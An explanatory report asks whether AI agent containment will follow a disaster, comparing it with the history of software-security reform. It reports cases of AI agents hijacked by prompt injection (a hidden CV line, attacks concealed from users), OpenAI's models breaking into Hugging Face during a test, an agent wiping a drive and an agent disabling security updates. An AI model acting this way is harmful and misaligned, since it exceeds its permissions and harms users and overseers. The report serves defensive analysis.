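# Does the history of software security predict that AI agent containment will wait for a disaster?

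## What agent containment is and what waiting for a disaster would mean

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, such as by running code, browsing the web or changing files, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agent containment means limits on what an agent can reach and do, enforced from outside the model regardless of how the model behaves. In computer security, many lasting reforms came only after an attack or a failure had done serious damage, though a few came earlier. Whether containment will come before or after such damage is an open question. It became pressing in July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

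A chatbot needs much less containment than an agent. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, point out that a chatbot's user has to read an answer to benefit from it, so a person routinely checks the output. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone checks them.

### The layers around a coding agent

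Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a company's billing program. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, where it can change the project's files and read the rest of the disk. The disk holds credentials, the keys and passwords that programs use to log in to other services, and one of them opens the live customer database. The agent also has an internet connection to look things up and download other people's code. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment provides. Without containment, then, the agent can do more or less anything the developer could do on that laptop.

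Containment usually starts with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and by default the agent can write to little beyond the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A mistaken command to delete everything would delete the working copy of the billing program, but not the developer's other files or the project's stored history, which Codex makes read-only.

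Sandboxes vary in what they cover. The one built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts the system commands the agent runs, but not its file-editing tools or its connections to other software. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, encloses everything and provides the strongest separation between the agent and the laptop, but someone has to set it up and install the developer's usual tools. No sandbox protects the code the developer gave the agent to work on. If the agent introduces a bug into the billing code, the bug will still be there when the code is used outside the sandbox.

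Network limits determine which outside machines the agent can contact. Codex gives the agent's commands no network access unless the user turns it on. OpenAI's own engineers need more access than that. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company lists approved destinations, blocks certain others, and requires approval for any unfamiliar site. Such limits can stop an agent from sending the customer database to a stranger or meddling with somebody else's servers. They also immediately inconvenience the developer, because the agent can't fetch a missing component until its source is on the list, and someone has to maintain the list. Data could still leave through any approved destination, and Anthropic cautions that any arrangement that allows outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

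Narrow credentials limit the damage if the sandbox or the network rules fail. The billing agent might get a one-hour key to a test database but never the key to the live one. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's key to GitHub, a site where developers store code, outside the sandbox and gives the agent a more limited substitute. The drawback is that someone has to work out beforehand what access each task requires, and if they allow too little, the agent stalls.

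It is understandable that people skip containment, since limiting an agent's access adds friction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance published in May by six security agencies from five countries, includes an invented scenario about this. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool the agent uses gets all of the agent's permissions.

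Human approval can catch an action that every technical rule permits. Codex, on its standard settings, stops and asks before it edits files outside the project or uses the network. The six agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. But each approval takes a person's attention. A prompt every few minutes removes much of the reason for having an agent, and someone who clicks "yes" forty times a day is probably not reviewing much. Asking rarely is also a problem. Hayum and colleagues say that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents 3 of them for approval creates "merely an illusion of oversight".

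To reduce the interruptions, OpenAI offers a second AI model that reviews the agent's requests and approves the low-risk ones. This takes extra computing and replaces a person's judgement with a model's. Anthropic offers something similar, which it describes as a check on single actions rather than a boundary. Both companies also let users turn the prompts off entirely, through settings whose names begin with "dangerously". OpenAI's setting also turns off the sandbox.

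Monitoring doesn't prevent failures on its own, but it can shorten them. It includes logs of what the agent did, alerts when it does something odd, and a way to halt it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged all three again in July. The logs are bulky and repetitive, and agents can act faster than people can watch. At OpenAI, an AI system reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team. Logs may also contain source code and private data, so a company that keeps them has to protect them. Codex doesn't export these logs unless the customer asks for them. Halting an agent midway through changing a database may also leave the database half changed.

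### Why training the model does not do the same job

AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, put the user's instructions above a stranger's, and check before doing something drastic. This training changes what a model tends to do, while containment limits the damage when the training fails. Both are useful, just as a bank has reason to vet its cashiers and also limit the cash in each till.

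Hayum and colleagues say training is essential but not sufficient. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, so nobody can test every case, and it is hard to confirm that retraining has removed a particular weakness.

Prompt injection is the best-studied weakness of this kind. It happens when an agent reads text in a web page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by marking the user's text so that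 the database could never run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent mark, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and recommends focusing on fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly every scenario, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of the hijacking. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type because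 the contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the agent's earlier conversation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, even a low success rate is a risk when attackers can easily try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Hayum and colleagues cite one that deleted all the files on a user's hard drive because it misunderstood an instruction. The six agencies imagine another that is told to keep a computer system running without interruption and turns off security updates because they require a restart. On a literal reading, it is doing what its owner asked.

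This is a slightly unfamiliar problem for security staff, who are used to keeping intruders out. Luke Hinds makes that point in an interview with Deslandes (2026), in *The security industry is unprepared for AI agents*. His company sells security for agents, but the point seems right. It is also the main argument for containment over better ways of detecting attacks, because a network rule that blocks a transfer of customer data works equally well whether the agent is following a stranger's hidden instructions, misunderstanding its owner, or pursuing its task too literally.

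### Near misses, costly incidents and disasters

Whether containment "will wait for a disaster" depends on what counts as a disaster. A near miss is a safeguard failure that does little or no lasting harm, such as the billing agent getting out of its sandbox and reading some colleagues' files but changing nothing. A costly incident does real damage that the victims can absorb. For example, the agent wipes the live customer database, and the company spends a month and several million dollars recovering. A disaster kills people, disables essential services or causes losses in the billions of dollars. The same agent could conceivably cause one by making the same mistake inside a hospital network or software that thousands of companies share.

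*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines disaster more narrowly. It classes near misses as hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and defines incidents as events that do cause harm. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An agent failure that killed one person would be a serious incident under the OECD definitions, but a disaster under the definition above. The broader definition suits a question about history better because few if any software failures have overwhelmed a whole society. Under the OECD definition, almost no security reform could have waited for a disaster, so the answer would be trivial.

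Perset and Aranda also allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. In this report, ten thousand unrelated thefts do not count as a disaster, but a single flaw that reaches ten thousand companies might.

A warning shot is a limited failure that shows a larger one is possible. It can be a near miss or a damaging incident, and a near miss may well be more informative. But outsiders learn of a near miss only if somebody reports it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, includes near-miss reporting among the design questions for an American system.

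### What counts as reform

A change counts as reform only if it is a default, a rule, a staffed body or a budget, and only if it outlasts the news coverage. Defaults matter because most people never change them. Codex's network access, for example, is closed by default. A rule needs somebody able to enforce it, such as a regulator or an employer. OpenAI, for example, applies settings to Codex that its own staff cannot override. The apologies and pledges that reliably follow embarrassing failures don't count, and neither does an emergency repair to the one flaw that caused the trouble. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but their guidance alone doesn't count because no organisation has to follow it. It would count if a regulator or a large customer made it a condition of doing business.

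Changes adopted since July 2026 are too recent to have shown whether they will last. The best available evidence is whether they have become part of someone's job, a line in a budget, or a setting that stays in place until someone changes it, because such changes do not need renewed enthusiasm to continue.

A reform here means a lasting change in practice, institutions or funding. It is late if it follows serious harm of the kind it addresses, and early if it comes before such harm. A series of damaging incidents also counts as serious harm, so a late reform did not necessarily wait for a disaster. Reform of agent containment would be complete, though failures would still happen, once the main layers were standard for any agent with access to something important. Running such an agent without them would then take deliberate effort or break a rule.

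### Three predictions

The bleakest prediction is that nothing lasting changes before a disaster. Hayum and colleagues come close to it when they warn that, without mature ways of judging when to trust an agent, its adoption either stalls or "advances unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction". In January, the software developer Simon Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). He was referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986, and to how people get used to an unsafe practice when they repeat it and nothing bad happens. Willison admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and had been wrong every time.

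A second possibility is that incidents bring partial reform and only a disaster completes it. David C's history of SQL injection, an older attack on databases, supports only the first part. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the attack then became rare on websites. David C fears the same sequence for prompt injection. His history includes many damaging incidents but no single disaster that completed the reform.

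The hopeful prediction is that reform can be complete before any disaster. On the same day as the Challenger forecast, Willison made a prediction that supports part of this. He said 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing", which is one of several layers of containment. He thinks the technology largely exists, there is money in getting it right, and what remains is to make it easy enough that people will use it.

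The bleakest of the three is the easiest to refute, because a single lasting change before a disaster would disprove it, and Codex's network default may already qualify. Choosing between the other two is harder, because both fit the facts equally well while reform is partial and no disaster has happened. Earlier cases in software security can help if they show which conditions let some reforms finish early. These cases need careful handling, because a reform that worked in time may leave little evidence compared with a disaster, which leaves an inquiry and a date.

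## How incidents produced new institutions

US federal agencies reported 30,659 security incidents in the 2022 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.) Hardly any of those incidents changed anything beyond the system that failed. An incident that leads to a lasting reform usually has to get through six steps:

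1. People with influence pay attention to it.
2. They agree, more or less, on what caused it.
3. Somebody has a remedy already drafted.
4. Somebody with authority takes charge of the remedy.
5. Money arrives to pay for it.
6. The arrangement persists after the attention has gone.

Nobody proposed the list in exactly this form. It combines three theories from political science.

Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that move an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon popularised the term in 1984 and applied it to disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad, and that later writers have mostly kept the narrower idea of a sudden, unpredictable event. Birkland's 1997 definition also requires that officials and the public learn of the event at practically the same time.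 Computer break-ins often don't meet that condition, because the victim may take months to notice and then has reasons to keep quiet.

People don't automatically agree on what caused an event. Some theorists think an event makes the real problem clearer, an idea Birkland finds appealing but treats cautiously. More reliably, an event gives people who already wanted a change a better argument for it, though their opponents have arguments too. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a policy monopoly: stable conditions that control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. In software, the customary explanation of a break-in might be a careless employee or an unusually clever attacker. As long as everyone accepts that explanation, nobody has to change the product.

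The idea that a remedy must be drafted in advance comes from Kingdon. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and a "policy window" opens when all three line up. Somebody then has to connect the solution to the problem before the window closes, usually quite soon. Writing a workable rule from nothing tends to take longer than that, so the solutions that get adopted are often ones written years earlier for a slightly different purpose. Focusing events can open such windows, but *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) points out that not every event does.

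Money and persistence matter because public attention fades, in a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle in 1972. An alarming event turns a specialists' worry into a popular cause, and for a while people are optimistic about fixing it. Then they learn what a fix would cost and who would pay, and their interest moves to something newer. Downs thought that the bodies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic phase usually survive the decline in interest. If so, advocates should get staff and a budget first and leave refinements for later.

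Birkland worked mostly on natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and Downs on pollution, so their ideas may not fully apply to software. It is also fairly easy to find all six steps in the history of a successful reform. The list is useful only if it can also be used to identify which step was missing when a reform failed.

### The Morris worm

The US military had plenty of warning that its computers were insecure. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation concluded that existing technology could not secure a computer that was open to users without security clearance. In 1972 James Anderson led a similar study for the Air Force, which described a type of programming error that the first famous internet attack exploited sixteen years later.

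The two reports encouraged a good deal of research and, in 1983, a set of government standards for secure computers. But the early internet mostly connected universities and research laboratories, whose computers did not meet those standards. Their owners had little reason to pay for ones that did, because the people on the network largely knew and trusted each other.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Morris meant it as a harmless way to measure the network, but a bug made it spread so aggressively that the computers it reached became too busy to do anything else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) repeats the usual figure of about 6,000 machines, or 10% of the internet. That figure is a guess. According to the programmer Paul Graham,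 a friend of Morris's, somebody supposed that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm might have reached a tenth of them.

Researchers improvised the defence against the worm. At 2:28 in the morning a scientist at Berkeley posted a warning that the university was under attack, and minutes later a colleague at MIT urged other sites to disconnect. Researchers around the country spent the next two days analysing the worm. The defence worked because enough of them had each other's phone numbers. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the teams that respond to such attacks, describes them phoning people they knew and wondering whether a supposed repair file was really another virus.

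The worm got everyone's attention on the same night, but people disagreed about its cause. Some blamed Morris, and a Cornell commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. A newspaper reader blamed the manufacturers for shipping computers with the holes in them. The commission also noted that Morris's profession had no clear rules about security or where to report a flaw. Five days after the worm, the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), held a meeting to review what had happened. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, those present concluded that somebody needed to be in charge next time, which blamed none of them and was by far the least expensive problem to fix.

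Ware and Anderson had asked for a different remedy, computers with security designed into them. But as Slayton and Clarke explain, the internet's trusting standards were by then built into thousands of working machines, and changing them would have been slow and expensive. The government instead adopted roughly what the volunteers had just spent two nights doing, with the addition of a permanent phone number. People had seen that approach work only days earlier.

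The fourth and fifth steps were unusually easy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored the internet, so nobody questioned its authority. It could turn to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Through what Slayton and Clarke call "a handshake agreement", the two set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) and put Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, in charge. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December 1988, and the first call came in that night. By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people to work on it part-time. Some early staff had no background in security. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, joined after seeing what the job involved and eventually became a leader in helping other countries set up teams.

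The founding took 34 days, not the 72 hours given in later testimony. That is still fast for a government, but it counts only the time to an announcement.

### Fifteen years of building trust

CERT's founders intended it to be one team among many, each looking after its own network. For this to help, the teams had to share information that attackers could use, so they had to trust each other. In 1989 another worm infected computers around the world. Experts at different sites analysed it separately, made small errors, and failed to notice that they were all studying the same worm. They would have realised this quickly if they had had a way to share notes.

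CERT and ten other teams set up a joint system in 1990. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies. In 1992 it became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), partly because the old name made it sound like an American operation. A new member needed a nomination from an existing one and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. Members seem to have built much of their trust over dinner. Ken van Wyk, an early CERT employee, told Slayton and Clarke that after closed meetings everyone would go out to a restaurant, where trust "slowly gets built up".

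Trust built in person is hard to maintain in a large group. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, and 39% of them were businesses that might be competing with each other or bound to secrecy by their customers. A year later a FIRST task force warned that maintaining trust would be "a major challenge". The members responded with written standards, a handbook for new teams and, in Europe, a scheme for accrediting them. Even so, when the Melissa virus spread in 1999, large parts of the world had no team to call. By the early 2000s, some of the arrangements were global and others were confined to one region.

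Teams like CERT often formed after their own founders had a bad experience, so the model did not simply spread outwards from Pittsburgh. Denmark's academic network got a team in 1991, after two Danish hackers tried to break into NASA's computers. Three Australian universities decided they needed one in 1992, when hackers used their machines to attack American and European government sites. NASA helped pay for Australia's internet connection, so the universities had money at stake. When the Australian government turned down their request for funding, they started a team anyway on a very small budget. The Danes and the Australians had presumably heard of the Morris worm, but an incident in another country doesn't seem to have been enough to make them start a team.

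It is hard to say whether CERT came early or late. The worm destroyed no data, and most machines were working again within days. Slayton and Clarke note that it could have been far worse if Morris had wanted to do damage. If the harm in question is a malicious worm, CERT came early, because a limited failure was enough to produce it. This is why the Foundation for American Innovation thinks society should welcome such accidents. But CERT cleaned up after attacks. The insecure computers Ware and Anderson had worried about stayed in use, and far more expensive worms arrived in the early 2000s.

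### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

The largest group of American security reforms since then came from two incidents within six months of each other. The first was at SolarWinds, a company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. From February 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid their own code in SolarWinds updates. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received an update containing the code. The intruders stole information from a much smaller number, including the Treasury and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. Nobody noticed until December, when FireEye, a private security company, discovered it was a victim.

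The second incident was much more visible. On 7 May 2021, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, for most of a week, and filling stations ran out of fuel. Because the attack disabled an essential service, it counts as a disaster, though a short one. SolarWinds is harder to classify because the value of stolen secrets is hard to estimate.

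Four changes followed. How quickly each arrived, and how well it lasted, depended a great deal on who had the authority to make it.

The president acted first, issuing *Executive Order 14028* on 12 May 2021, five days after Colonial shut down. But Reuters had reported on a draft in March, and GAO traces the order partly to SolarWinds. The order also called for suppliers to provide a list of the components in their software, an idea the Commerce Department had been working on since 2018. This timing fits Kingdon's account well, because the remedy already existed and Colonial can at most have sped up its adoption.

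The order gave federal agencies 180 days to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A president can't simply order private companies to write better software, but the government buys a great deal of it, so under the order, companies that wanted to sell to the government would have to attest that they followed secure practices. By March 2024 agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 leadership and oversight tasks that GAO examined. Many of these were tasks like issuing guidance, so the completion rate is better evidence that agencies were diligent than that their systems were secure.

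Agencies started collecting the attestation forms in 2024, and the White House budget office cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026. The office complained about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Each agency can now decide what to ask of its suppliers. Steve Lipner, who runs an association of software companies, objected in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the forms covered only some of the practices the government itself recommended, though he didn't find them especially burdensome.

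The requirement was easy to remove because it rested on two memoranda. Officials had planned to write it into the federal purchasing regulations, where it would have been harder to remove. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the Trump administration had already dropped that plan.

### A regulator that already had the power

The pipeline rules have done better. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before the attack, its cybersecurity recommendations for pipeline companies were voluntary. Three weeks after the attack, it issued a directive requiring the most important operators to report incidents to the government, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and compare their practices with the earlier recommendations. A later TSA directive, *Security Directive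 Pipeline-2021-01D*, continues these requirements. A second directive, issued in July, required operators to prepare a plan for keeping fuel moving during an attack and to have an outsider review the design of their systems every year.

TSA could move this fast because it can issue security directives in an emergency without first asking for public comment, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Congress gave it that power in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. In effect, officials used authority created by one disaster to respond to another, twenty years later and in a different industry.

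Acting quickly had drawbacks. Operators complained that the second directive was too rigid, and in July 2022 TSA (2022) reissued it with more emphasis on the results operators had to achieve. The directives also expire after about a year, so they have to be renewed each summer, as they have been so far. A notice from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2025) records the 2024 renewals, and TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* provides for the second series to continue into 2026.

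### A law still waiting for its rule

Neither TSA nor the president could make hospitals, power companies and banks report attacks, so Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to SolarWinds and Colonial, and says that fear of Russian attacks after the invasion of Ukraine added to the urgency. Under CIRCIA, a company that runs critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.

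The reporting requirement in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is not yet in force. It depends on a detailed rule, which Congress left to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security. Congress allowed two years for a draft and another 18 months for the final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the draft in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that CISA then planned to finish in September 2026, after a lapse in the department's funding had delayed its meetings with industry. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. On that date, only federal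 civilian agencies had any duty to report incidents to CISA, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

This resembles Downs's cycle. The public cared about fuel shortages in May 2021, but by 2024 the people still paying attention were mainly those who would have to file the reports. CISA expected the draft rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations, and many of them asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. Some of this is reasonable, since a company under attack does not need four agencies asking it the same questions. But no comparable group asked for more reporting.

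CIRCIA may be the most durable of the four changes, because a new administration can cancel a memorandum but would need Congress to repeal a law. Until its reporting rule takes effect, the government relies on voluntary reports for most of what it learns about attacks on private companies, much as it did before SolarWinds.

### A board that never investigated SolarWinds

The fourth change addressed the second of the six steps. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes the causes. Security experts had for decades wanted an equivalent for computers. Executive Order 14028 created the Cyber Safety Review Board to fill that role and required it to begin with the SolarWinds break-in of December 2020.

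The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, as it had been ordered to do. It first met in early 2022, and the department's leaders asked it to look at a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on millions of computers. Robert Silvers, the board's chair, told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that there was more to learn elsewhere. The GAO's draft report recommended that the board carry out the review as ordered. The department objected that this would duplicate earlier work, and the final version recorded the requirement as fully implemented, based on the Log4j report and a White House review that the GAO had not seen. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had wanted a detailed public account of the attack and said that a secret report did not provide one.

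The omission may have mattered. The SolarWinds intruders also used a flaw in a Microsoft product, and ProPublica reported that Microsoft had known about the flaw for years without fixing it. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email of senior US officials through other weaknesses at Microsoft. Senator Ron Wyden thinks real oversight after SolarWinds might have prevented the 2023 breach. The department replied that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the later problems. No one can settle this now, but a public inquiry would probably have put Microsoft under pressure about two years sooner.

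The reports the board did produce were useful, and a good result for a committee of 15 unpaid volunteers. The first, in July 2022, covered Log4j and made 19 recommendations. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group, and Silvers credits the first two reports with helping to bring about new federal rules on mobile phones. In the third, in April 2024, the board blamed the 2023 email break-in on a "cascade" of failures at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation.

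The board's members were volunteers because a president had created it by order, and only Congress can give such a board a budget or the power to demand evidence. It had no full-time staff, no dedicated funding and no subpoena power, and it was part of the department whose work it might have to criticise. Several members worked for competitors of the companies under review, and some stepped aside from the Microsoft inquiry for that reason. In 2023 the department drafted a bill to make the board permanent, with money, staff and limited subpoena powers, but a year later the bill still had no sponsor.

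There was little to stop the next administration from emptying the Cyber Safety Review Board. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, saying it wanted to cut costs. This ended their fourth inquiry, into Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. The administration left the founding order in force, which Lawfare, a legal affairs site, took as a sign that the board might come back, but it has not yet done so. In November 2026 Microsoft's email, the air traffic control system, a large bank and an internal NSA network all failed within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found no federal agency that had published an account examining the failures together. The organisations mostly explained their own failures, and Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called these explanations self-serving,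 "while perhaps accurate".

The old board might not have helped here. It had never examined an accidental outage, and some of its critics had reasonable complaints about conflicts of interest. Two bills in Congress would create a successor. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Equifax

Equifax is one of three companies that keep credit records on nearly every American adult. In September 2017 it announced that hackers had taken the personal details of what turned out to be about 147 million people. The breach had almost all the features of a focusing event. It affected most American households, the chief executive left within three weeks, and several congressional committees held hearings.

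The cause of the Equifax breach was soon undisputed. The attackers had used a publicly known flaw about two months after a fix became available, and a House committee later called the breach entirely preventable. Companies already knew they should install fixes promptly, and in January 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed another remedy, federal inspections of the credit companies' security and automatic fines for each stolen record. By 2019 the breach had cost Equifax over a billion dollars, including a settlement with federal and state authorities. A decent system for installing updates would have cost far less, so money was not obviously the obstacle.

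Yet federal law hardly changed. Congress made credit freezes free, which helps people after a theft but doesn't prevent one. The Warren and Warner bill never came to a vote. New York extended its security rules to credit companies in 2018, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tightened its national rule in 2021. Both changes were worthwhile but modest for a breach that affected nearly half the country.

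The fourth step failed. The FTC was the natural agency to handle the problem, since it enforced the security rule that covered credit companies, but it had no routine power to inspect them and could not fine a company for breaking that rule the first time. In 2019 Congress's auditors recommended giving it the power to fine. Congress didn't, and by then there was little pressure to do so. The victims had never chosen Equifax and could not take their business elsewhere, and most of them had probably stopped thinking about it. TSA needed only three weeks to act after Colonial because Congress had given it emergency power twenty years before. If the FTC had held a similar power in 2017, it might have set deadlines for installing security fixes while the hearings were still going on.

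## How incidents changed engineering practice at Microsoft

Microsoft changed how it built software in the early 2000s, after two worms in 2001, even though no law required it to.

### Code Red and Nimda

The Code Red worm attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that measures internet traffic, counted more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. At that rate, Code Red would have infected 6,000 machines, the number usually attributed to the Morris worm, in three minutes. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw in June, but the victims had not installed it.

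Nimda appeared on 18 September and spread by email, through infected websites and through openings left by earlier worms. It reached Asia overnight, and PBS (2001) reported that thousands of European businesses opened the next morning with infected computers. Nobody knew how many machines it hit. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* cites one security company's count of 180,000 and another's estimate of about 2 million.

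The cost estimates are even rougher. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* put Code Red at $2.62 billion and Nimda at $635 million, though the consultancy later raised its Nimda estimate to $1.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* points out that outsiders can't check such figures because the firms that produce them keep their models secret. Those firms also sell security services. Two of them gave estimates for SoBig, a 2003 worm, that differed by a factor of nearly 30.

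Losses in the billions would make Code Red a disaster, but an unusual one, because much of the harm was working time lost in small amounts across many offices. Pinsent Masons' *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide* attributes about $1.5 billion of the estimated losses to lost productivity.

### Pressure from buyers

A week after Nimda, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on what technology to buy, published a bulletin about IIS. Its analyst John Pescatore told companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to immediately investigate alternatives such as Apache, a free web server. He conceded that the rivals had had security failures too. But fixes for IIS arrived "almost weekly", as Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) quotes the bulletin, and installing them made IIS more expensive to own. The Register (2001) reported that Gartner had lost faith in Microsoft's ability to repair IIS and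 also advised holding off on the company's newer .NET products.

The advice changed the accepted explanation of the worms. A fix for Code Red already existed, so it was easy to blame careless customers. Pescatore instead blamed the constant stream of fixes. This seems fair, because a customer who has to install a fix nearly every week will eventually miss one. LinuxSecurity's *Microsoft stands by IIS despite Gartner recommendation* reports that Microsoft first responded that IIS was as secure as comparable products.

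### The memo and the halt

Four months later the company's position had changed. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, emailed every employee to say that security would be a key priority for years to come. The company's programme, called Trustworthy Computing, also covered privacy, reliability and business integrity. Poll's *Two decades of secure software development* places the email at the start of serious industry attention to security.

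After the email, Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on the forthcoming Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). During this "security push", teams worked out how an attacker might get into each part of the product, reread their code and tried to break it. Microsoft's database, email server and Office teams had completed their own pushes by July, according to a timeline in eWeek.

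The timing was partly an accident. Windows Server 2003 was already in testing when the order came, so its engineers had to squeeze into a few weeks what they should have been doing for years. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, admit this, but add that a late review turned out to be useful anyway, because it also covers old code that engineers carry over from earlier versions. (Steve Lipner, who much later objected to the federal attestation forms, was then at Microsoft, as was Michael Howard.)

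No comparable worm struck in 2002. In January 2003, Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, as Bekker (2002) reported in *Microsoft Puts Out 5 Security Bulletins Overnight*. The two consultancies' damage estimates were unusually close, at $1.05 billion and $1.25 billion. In August, Blaster attacked Windows itself, on home and office computers. A student project at Stanford University (2003) reports that the university spent an estimated $1.5 million in staff time cleaning its machines, even though the worm destroyed nothing.

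Both worms hit software that people already owned, which the push could do little about. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (April 2003) predicted that the improved server systems would take several years to make up even half of those in use.

Microsoft could reach existing computers only through updates. Windows XP, the version most home users had, already included a firewall, which blocks connections that the computer did not start. Blaster arrived through such connections, but the firewall was off unless the owner turned it on, and most owners had probably never heard of it. In August 2004 Microsoft released a free update, Service Pack 2, that turned the firewall on by default and so protected even people who knew nothing about worms.

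### The Security Development Lifecycle

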